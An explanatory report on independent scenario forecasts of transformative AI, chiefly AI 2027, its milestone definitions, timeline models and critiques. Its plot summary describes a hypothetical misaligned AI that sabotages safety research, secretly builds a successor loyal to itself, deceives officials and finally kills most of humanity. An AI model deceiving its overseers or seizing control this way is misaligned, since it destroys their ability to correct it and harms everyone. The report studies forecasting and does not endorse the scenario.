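# Scenario forecasts of transformative AI: how independent groups make them and how accurate they have been

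## What a scenario forecast is and who produces them

A scenario forecast is a dated, concrete account of one possible future, offered as a prediction that readers can check once the dates have passed. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use these forecasts to describe, month by month or year by year, how today's systems might come to match and then surpass people at most intellectual work. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025. *AI 2027* predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution, and described how this might happen.

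Kokotajlo and colleagues chose a story over an essay partly because very few people had tried to describe a plausible path to human-level AI, even though the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted it within five years. Claims about the future also tend to be too vague for anyone to settle afterwards who was right. The group called forecasting such a path impossible and compared it to predicting the course of a third world war in 2027, but thought it worth attempting, much as the American military games out a conflict over Taiwan.

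### Basic terms

*Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky, of the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a definition of this kind in 2016, and later forecasters made it measurable, for instance as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues recount in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND. (Language models produced most of the review's prose, its authors disclose, and the human team then corrected wrong citations and outdated facts. It serves better as a map of the field than as the last word on any one figure.)

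*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Definitions set different thresholds, so a date for AGI means little unless the forecaster says which threshold it refers to. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work. A stricter definition, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, requires a system to beat the best human professionals at virtually all tasks. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead adapted the tests that psychologists use on people, covering ten areas such as reasoning, memory and perception. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the largest gaps.

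*Superintelligence* (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Takeoff* is the period from the automation of coding to superintelligence, and a faster takeoff is a shorter one. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI that does AI research will help build better AI, which will do the research even faster. They call the extreme case of this feedback loop an *intelligence explosion*.

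Forecasts can also differ in which stage of a technology they describe. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it; its wide use in products; and its measurable effects on jobs, productivity or national security. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so the old lags may not apply to AI. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment before 2045 could both be right. Surveys and prediction platforms mostly ask about the first stage. A scenario forecast has to date all three, which is one reason so many of its claims can be wrong.

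### The plot of *AI 2027*

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its rivals. In late 2025 it trains Agent-1, the successor to its public model Agent-0, chiefly to help with AI research. In mid-2026 China starts to pool the work of its AI companies. Agent-2 follows in January 2027, and Chinese spies steal it in February. From March, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do OpenBrain's coding. By September Agent-4 is a better AI researcher than any human, and 300,000 copies of it make a year's progress in algorithms every week. It is also misaligned, meaning that training has left it with aims its makers did not intend. Staff find signs that it is sabotaging safety research, a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*, and in October a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using it.

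In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs Agent-5 to serve its own interests, and Agent-5 wins the trust of officials and generals. In 2029, Agent-5 reaches a sham peace with China's AI, which is also misaligned. Robots spread through the economy, and in mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds models whose reasoning people can read. Their successor, Safer-4, becomes an aligned superintelligence in April 2028. A treaty with China follows, and then enormous wealth, while a small committee controls the AIs.

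In AI 2027, most of the drama of 2027 comes from AI speeding up AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this speedup with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain, the fictional company in the scenario, makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 25 in August and about 50 in September. It covers only better algorithms, which Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate to be about half of AI progress; the other half comes from more computing power. The multiplier is a relative speed, so if human researchers would run into diminishing returns after five to ten years, AIs with a multiplier of 100 would do so after 18 to 37 days.

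The authors are more confident in some parts of the scenario than in others. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, they gave roughly their median guess, in which AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing all humans at everything. They found it plausible that this progress could be up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

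### Four products that readers often confuse

*AI 2027* is a *predicted scenario*. It commits to one course of events, and its stated goal is predictive accuracy. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that the team tried to write what it thought most likely on the large points (the timing, whether the AIs turn out misaligned, and how far the government gets involved). It then filled in details that it knew were individually improbable. For example, Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular kind of goals that the AIs in the story end up with. A single far-fetched detail is therefore not enough to show that the forecast is wrong, although an author could abuse that defence.

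Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have solved the problem either. In Lifland's example, each month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary, so the best guess for any single month is that nothing extraordinary happens. But if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event over 24 months is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A two-year story without any shocks is therefore slightly less likely than not. Lifland thought in retrospect that the team had probably included too few shocks.

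A *probability distribution over dates* gives the probability that a milestone arrives in each possible year, without describing the events that lead to it. Forecasters usually report the median, the year by which they give a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. The mode is the single most likely year. For AI, the median is often later than the mode, because the milestone might take many decades but cannot arrive before today. The title of *AI 2027* caused some confusion between the two. In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the site explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Co-author Scott Alexander had already explained this on launch day in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028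 while the team was writing, and that other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

Some forecasters derive their probability distribution from a model. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy started from estimates of how much computation the human brain performs, and projected when developers could afford comparable amounts. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, with substantial probability in the 2030s and 2040s. Others collect judgements from surveys or crowds. All these forecasts give dates and probabilities, but they don't describe specific events, such as thefts, or the parties involved.

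*Exploratory scenarios* usually come in sets, and their authors don't say which one will happen. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five of them in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025). For *Threshold 2030* (2025), the research nonprofit Convergence Analysis brought together economists and AI specialists to consider how three levels of AI capability in 2030 would each affect the economy. The method comes from planning. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without waiting for agreement on how likely it is, and the RAND team would like governments to treat AGI forecasts the same way. This makes sense for planners, but it makes forecasters less accountable, because an exploratory set can be proved wrong only if events fall outside every scenario in it, which is unlikely if the set is broad enough.

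A *normative scenario* describes what should happen. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, published one in July 2026 called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as recommending a verified slowdown between the United States and China, and the group's fundraising page presents it as what "should happen instead" of the *AI 2027* forecast.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is a second conditional prediction, not a normative scenario, although it turns out far better than the race ending. Lifland told AXRP that the authors considered the race ending more likely and wrote the alternative partly to work out what success would look like. For a while they tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the safety problem within two or three months, but they could not make the geopolitics believable. The ending they published involves more luck than they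 would want anyone to rely on. In a footnote on the AI Futures Project's scenario site, the authors also deny that the race ending is meant as a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope that what they depict will not happen.

### The main producers

Few people outside AI companies and governments do this work. Alexander named two people, L Rudolf L and Josh C, who had written AI scenarios before *AI 2027*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It argues from trends in computing power and algorithms that AGI by 2027 is plausible and that superintelligence could follow soon after. The essay has less month-by-month detail than *AI 2027* but similarly commits Aschenbrenner to a single trajectory.

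Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford, studies what an intelligence explosion would involve. Its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets out the "grand challenges" that very fast progress would bring, and Kokotajlo and colleagues refer readers to it for risks beyond loss of control. Epoch AI measures trends in AI, and its researchers found in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. *AI 2027* uses Epoch AI's estimate that the price of a given level of AI capability falls about fiftyfold a year.

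The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly questions the same experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and published the first results in November 2025. Sarma and colleagues highlight the panel's wide disagreement on whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list of hard problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this 81%, and another quarter gave only 30%. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from large numbers of people. Its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The site needs checkable criteria for AGI, and these set a lower bar than many definitions, which probably makes its dates earlier.

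| Producer | Best-known work | Date | Kind of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Predicted scenario, with two endings |
| AI Futures Project | AI Futures Model | December 2025 | Probability distribution over dates |
| AI Futures Project | *AI 2040: Plan A* | July 2026 | Normative scenario |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | Predicted scenario, in essay form |
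| Centre for Future Generations | *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* | 2025 | Exploratory scenarios |
| Convergence Analysis | *Threshold 2030* | 2025 | Exploratory scenarios |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | From November 2025 | Probability distributions, over dates and other outcomes |
| Metaculus | Community forecasts of AGI | Continuous | Probability distribution over dates |
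| Forethought | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 2025 | Closest to normative, but an analysis without a storyline |
| Epoch AI | Measurements of training computation | 2024 for the growth rate above | None of the four; data that other forecasters use |

The AI Futures Project appears three times because it made three of the four products. The AI Futures Model, in the second row, is interactive, and the group maintains it on its own site and revises it as evidence comes in. A headline about what "the *AI 2027* team" now expects may therefore refer to a story, a distribution or a proposal.

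### The AI Futures Project

Daniel Kokotajlo founded the organisation, originally called Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc., in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. He had left a philosophy PhD to work at AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and then at OpenAI. He wrote on the AI Futures Project blog that he quit OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. In August 2021, before OpenAI hired him, he had posted *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario that gained him a reputation as a forecaster. In it he promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond. According to Astral Codex Ten, his job at OpenAI limited what he could say in public, and he set up the new group to write that sequel.

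Work on *AI 2027* began slightly before the organisation was founded. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Lifland had co-created TextAttack, a software tool for finding inputs that fool language models, and had worked on the AI research assistant Elicit. At publication he ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme. Thomas Larsen joined around mid-2024. He had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and had previously done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Romeo Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard who had held a fellowship in AI policy, worked part-time and produced the forecasts of computing power and security. Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them readable and disclaims credit for the forecast itself. Before publication, the team ran about 25 tabletop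 exercises, in which participants act out how a crisis might unfold, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

"Independent" here means that the producers do not currently work for a company that develops AI or for a government. This is a fairly weak test, since it does not cover past jobs, investments or who funds the work. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both pass, although they used to work at OpenAI. So does Jonas Vollmer, whom Alexander listed among the original team, although his investment firm had bought an early stake in Anthropic.

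Even the weak test is useful, because a company that announces AGI within five years is also describing its own product to investors. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. But independent forecasters have less information. In the same review, Sarma and colleagues identify how much AI is speeding up AI research as the most important leading indicator of a takeoff, and the companies are in the best position to track it. Outsiders have to infer it from published test scores, revenue and whatever the companies choose to disclose.

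## Choosing the milestone and stating the probability

The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at roughly the same time. The AI Futures Project, which cites the survey in *AI Futures Model* (2025), thinks most experts have not considered the question very hard. The group has largely dropped the term AGI from its own forecasts in favor of narrower milestones.

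### The definitions side by side

*AI 2027* relied on a milestone called the Superhuman Coder, which *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defined by speed and quantity as well as skill. Using 5% of its computing power, an AI company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The speed and quantity requirements added about four months to the forecast date in one of the paper's two models. For the other model, Lifland estimated that meeting them would take about seven more months of progress at the 2024 rate.

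The Automated Coder, which replaced it as the headline milestone in December 2025, has a weaker efficiency requirement. It too may use only 5% of the company's computing power, but it doesn't have to be 30 times as fast or run in 30 times as many copies. It qualifies if a company with no human coders would progress as fast as one with no coding AIs, so an AI could meet the standard even if the company would still gain from keeping its engineers.

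The definition of the Superhuman AI Researcher has also changed. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) required it to do the best human researcher's job 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies. Since December 2025, the definition has only required it to match a research staff whose members are all as good as the company's best researcher. The group's recent forecasts of this milestone for 2027 therefore use a lower standard than the one AI meets in August 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario.

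A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that the word "virtually" in "virtually all cognitive tasks" made the definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) useless. The reader compared it to forecasting when spaceships will travel at "almost" the speed of light, where each extra percentage point is much harder to reach than the last. In its model, however, the group sets the threshold at 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

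Metaculus defines its milestones with checklists. One of its questions was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, but its criteria were modest enough that Metaculus now calls the milestone "weakly general" AI. A separate question on the "first general AI system" is harder and includes a robotics test. Checklists reduce arguments over whether a milestone has been reached, but they can lag behind capability, since someone has to demonstrate every item on a single system or credibly claim that the system could pass.

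| Milestone | What the AI must do | A median date, and when forecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder | Do AI research coding 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, with 30 agents per human engineer, on 5% of its computing power | 2030 (Lifland, April 2025) |
| Automated Coder | Replace all the company's coders and match what they would achieve without AI, on 5% of its computing power | Mid-2032 (Lifland, December 2025) |
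| Superhuman AI Researcher, original version | Do the best researcher's job 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies | July 2027, if the Superhuman Coder arrives in March 2027 (April 2025) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, current version | Match a staff made up entirely of top researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and also qualify as an Automated Coder | In 2027 (AI Futures Project, November 2026) |
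| TED-AI | With a large technology company's resources and three months' preparation, automate 95% of American remote jobs, though not all at once | January 2035 (Lifland, January 2026) |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 (expert panel, April–May 2026) |
| "Weakly general" AI, Metaculus | In one unified system: pass a Loebner-style Turing test, score 90% on a language-reasoning test, reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, and explore all 24 rooms of an Atari game within 100 hours of play | August 2028 (July 2026) |
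| "First general" AI, Metaculus | In one unified system: pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on broad knowledge and programming tests | October 2032 (July 2026) |

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Comparing one forecaster's dates for two milestones shows roughly how much the definition affects the forecast. In April 2025 Lifland's median was 2030 for the Superhuman Coder and 2031 for TED-AI. By January 2026 his median for TED-AI was two and a half years later than his latest median for the Automated Coder. The forecasts for the two Metaculus questions were about four years apart in July 2026. The forecast for the harder question had been April 2033 in February, according to a copy of the page saved by Longterm Wiki.

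Differences between people who use the same definition are at least as large. Jurkovic's median for the Superhuman Coder was 2028, Lifland's was 2030, and three professional forecasters at FutureSearch had a median of 2033, all under identical wording and conditions. In January 2026 Kokotajlo expected TED-AI by December 2030 and Lifland by January 2035.

The gap between 2027 and 2050 is therefore probably mostly real disagreement. The 2050 date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), whose threshold isn't obviously higher than TED-AI's. It requires less skill (the 90th percentile, whereas TED-AI must equal the top experts) but covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI could take a long time to reach that level in the last few. The comparisons above suggest that definitions explain perhaps five of the 23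 years. Part of the rest comes from different evidence, because the panel answered months before the reports that led the AI Futures Project to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

This split can't be exact, because people also disagree about how far apart the two milestones are. Someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly once it can do research will put the Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI within months of each other, while someone who expects a lack of computing power or data to stall research could put them a decade apart, using the same definitions.

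Forecasters who share a definition can still seem to disagree more than they do. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, put the chance under 50%, "but not so far under". He also pointed out that some people use "timelines" to mean the time left until human decisions no longer matter.

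### Forecasts with conditions attached

Many of these dates are conditional on there being no major disruption or slowdown. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast assumed no pandemic, nuclear war or other large catastrophe, no serious supply chain disruption, and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 2026).

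Between those two forecasts, the group was less consistent. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it admits that the supporting documents had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, while some forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. The group now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. It considers this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are, and this approach makes the forecast more useful to someone deciding whether to impose a slowdown.

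A conditional forecast, however, gives the probability of an event only if the condition holds. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance in 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. A headline that reports the 60% without the condition would wrongly suggest that the forecaster thinks the milestone will probably be reached in 2027.

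Conditions also make forecasts harder to score. A forecast is void if its condition fails, but "substantial" has no agreed threshold, so it is unclear whether the pauses companies made in 2026 count. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had suspended part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks that summer and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

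A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year and can hardly void a forecast that covers all of 2027. An open-ended halt at a leading company might, although a rival could take the lead and reach the milestone anyway. Forecasters who wait until afterwards to decide whether a pause voids the forecast can make their record look better by counting a success if the milestone arrives and declaring the forecast void if it doesn't. They can prevent this by stating beforehand how long a pause must last, and at which companies, to void the forecast, or by moving the deadline back by the length of the pause.

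### The most likely year and the median

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone these chances:

| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of having arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| Later or never | 48% | – |

The mode is 2027, as long as no later year gets more than 20%. The median is 2029, the year when the running total passes 50%. If that year's 12% is spread evenly, the median falls around the end of October. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year and still give three-to-one odds against the milestone arriving by the end of that year.

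*AI 2027* has the same structure. Kokotajlo and colleagues set the story in their most likely year (the mode), but their medians were later. The tail of late dates was long, and Lifland's 80% interval for the Superhuman Coder ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median, which exaggerated how far the forecasts had moved. The AI Futures Project concedes in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that it was partly responsible for the confusion because it had not displayed its medians prominently.

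The same post distinguishes both figures from the date a model gives when every input is at its median. That date can differ a lot from the median of many simulated runs, partly because some assumptions have no sensible middle value. In one of the April 2025 models, for example, the length of task that AIs can complete grows either exponentially or faster than exponentially. With the other inputs at their medians, the Superhuman Coder arrives in September 2028 if growth is exponential and in January 2027 if it is faster.

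By November 2026 the distinction between the mode and the median mattered less for the group's forecast of the Superhuman AI Researcher. If a forecaster puts more than half the probability on a single year, that year is both.

### Making "powerful AI by early 2027" checkable

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science policy office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. In late 2025 the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research tried to make this testable, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

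Even the probability was unclear. Anthropic's blog post used the words "we expect", its actual submission said such systems "could emerge", and an earlier essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that powerful AI might come as early as 2026 but could take much longer. Redwood assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. It then inferred from Amodei's description what the systems would have to do:

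- run AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people could;
- do virtually all the remote research work of any given company in most scientific fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

If AIs are obviously incapable of these things at the start of July 2027, Redwood would call the prediction clearly false. This deadline is generous because it counts the whole first half of the year as "early 2027". The statements that Redwood quotes include no exception for Anthropic if companies pause.

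Waiting until July 2027 to check Anthropic's prediction would leave little time to react if it was right, so Redwood also worked out what earlier progress the prediction implied. It used the trajectory in *AI 2027* as a template and placed powerful AI at September 2027 in that scenario. It judged that real progress by October 2025 had reached about the scenario's June 2025 level. The remaining 27 months of the scenario had to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so Redwood compressed the schedule to about 60% of its length.

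| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks at the company that AIs usually complete |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | About 1.5 hours of human work |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5x | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI replaces the engineers | Virtually all |
| February 2027 | – | Virtually all AI research, as well as engineering |

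Redwood put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Its main reason was the trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. On that trend, AIs at the end of 2026 would complete METR's 16-hour tasks about half the time, far short of replacing engineers. Redwood also halved METR's figures because real work inside a company is messier than test tasks. It expected December 2026 to look like the March 2026 row of the table. It said in advance that it would raise its estimate to perhaps 15% if AIs met the June marks.

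By November 2026, progress had been faster than Redwood expected but had not clearly kept to the schedule. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, a level that Redwood's trend did not reach until the end of the year. Half of 16 hours is one working day, the schedule's mark for March. The June mark would need a METR figure of about 160 hours, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

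Estimates of the speed-up differ. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in coding in April 2026, up from 1.25-fold seven months earlier, which would put the company ahead of schedule. But employees may overrate the tools they use and build. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's own median was twofold, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood privately estimated 1.7-fold for research labour as a whole, both below the June mark.

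The strongest evidence that 6% was too low came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Redwood had thought a gain of that size might require engineers to work ten times faster, and had given only a 15% chance of that happening by the end of 2026. Either AI is helping in ways the engineering figures don't measure, or one of the estimates is wrong.

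Redwood's schedule called for full automation of engineering in December, but it had not happened by then. Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI, probably the closest of their milestones to powerful AI, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, and Redwood's deadline is six months earlier than that. Anthropic's prediction will probably still fail, but its chance of coming true is much higher than 6%.

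## Estimating when AI will automate coding

To estimate when AI will automate coding, forecasters pick a quantity that rises as AI improves, predict what value it will have once AI can do all of a company's coding, and estimate when it will reach that value. Between April 2025 and August 2026, the AI Futures Project tried three such quantities: the length of the tasks that AI can complete, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and the revenue of AI companies. The target value is always partly a guess because nobody has observed full automation.

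### What a time horizon measures

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that gives the AI's chance of success at each task length, measured in human working time. The AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. AIs usually work faster than people, and in METR's early data they were about five times as fast on average.

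A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about a tenth as long. In METR's first report, the 80% horizon was typically a fifth of the 50% horizon. The AI Futures Project uses the 80% horizon in its models and counts a year as 2,000 working hours.

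### Extending the trend

The simpler of the two models that Lifland and Jurkovic published alongside *AI 2027* extends METR's trend until it reaches the level of the Superhuman Coder. It starts at 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025. Jurkovic set the target horizon at 1.5 months, and Lifland set it at 10 years. Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month projects in a real company would be good enough, but he required a much longer horizon on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people it timed were not top experts. His 80% interval for the target ran from one month to 1,200 years.

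The forecasters set the pace at one doubling every 4.5 months. This was a compromise between METR's trend since 2019 (seven months), its trend since 2024 (3.5 months) and the trend on another coding benchmark (2.5 months). Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant (exponential growth), 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before (superexponential growth) and 10% that growth would slow down. Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%.

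The model also adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, subtracts about one month because companies have better AI systems internally than the public has seen, and speeds up projected progress as AI begins to help with research. It runs the calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn from the forecasters' ranges, which gives a probability distribution over dates.

The superexponential assumption matters most. If the first doubling takes T months and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before, with r below 1, then n doublings take T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months. With T = 4.5 and r = 0.9, this is 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. Ten doublings then take about 29 months, compared with 45 if every doubling took 4.5 months. As n grows, the total approaches 45 months but never exceeds it, so infinitely many doublings fit within that time.

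| Target horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months, exponential | Months, superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (bottom of Lifland's interval) | 9.4 | 42 | 28 |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's interval) | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |
| Infinite | Infinite | Never | 45 |

These times leave out the three adjustments. Lifland's uncertainty about the target spreads the date over more than five years under exponential growth, but over only 13 months under superexponential growth. In the superexponential case, the date depends instead on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which the April model treated as fixed. If each doubling took 5% less time, Lifland's 10-year target would take 51 months to reach rather than 37.

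Lifland and Jurkovic had two main reasons for expecting superexponential growth. First, METR's trend had been faster since 2024, though they acknowledged that few data points supported this. The faster trend is weak evidence, because a one-time switch to a faster exponential would look the same so far. Second, they thought that, at least for people, going from one-month to two-month projects takes less extra skill than going from one-day to two-day projects.

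### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other April model, which he and Jurkovic called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. People who spent eight hours on each task had a median score of 0.66. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when METR counted the best of several attempts. The forecasters defined mastery of the benchmark as a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human would achieve on average. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the highest scores over time, assuming a ceiling of about 2.0, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

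An AI that masters RE-Bench could still be far from a Superhuman Coder, because RE-Bench tasks are short, automatically scored, and possible to do with little familiarity with large codebases. The forecasters therefore listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
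| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to frontier AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for the FutureSearch forecasters. The median of the total will be somewhat higher, because each gap has a long upper tail. The model converts these months into calendar time on the assumption that AI increasingly speeds up research. In Lifland's median case, algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast once the Superhuman Coder arrives.

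The weakest part is the estimated size of the gaps. For work without tests or detailed instructions, Lifland asked an OpenAI model to multiply three guessed ranges together and adopted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed about right. Jurkovic had some data from METR's messier tasks, on which AIs performed as well as they had on tidy ones 15 months earlier if the tasks were short, and seven months earlier if they were long. But he still adjusted the result by intuition, and his median estimate was a sixth of FutureSearch's.

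### titotal's critique and the reply

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who uses the name titotal, is the most thorough criticism of both models. Titotal compared the published explanation with the code, which was about 300 lines long. Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes.

The first objection concerned the shape of the superexponential curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had described it in words, so titotal worked out the equation. With the April inputs, the horizon after t months is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^−6.58. It reaches about nine million working years after 44 months and infinity after 45, and later values are meaningless. Although titotal acknowledged that a model with a finite target never reaches the infinite part, he argued that choosing such an odd curve requires a good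 reason. To show how loosely the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted the past equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

Lifland conceded that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, though he found titotal's alternative less plausible. He also thought the argument for superexponential growth was stronger at long horizons, because going from 100 years to 1,000 should be much easier than going from one day to ten. He maintained that even without any built-in superexponential effect, there would be more than a 10% chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027.

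The starting horizon also mattered surprisingly little. When a Reddit user replaced the initial 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, with a median of 2035. The change requires almost 36 extra doublings, which add more than 13 years under exponential growth. With Jurkovic's target, they add only 15 months under superexponential growth, because all the doublings together must take less than 45 months.

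In an appendix, Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the probability of superexponential growth. In May 2025 he had already replaced the fixed probability with one that rises as the horizon gets longer. This deals with the nanosecond case, but in the fast simulations the assumed curve still affects the date much more than the measured inputs do.

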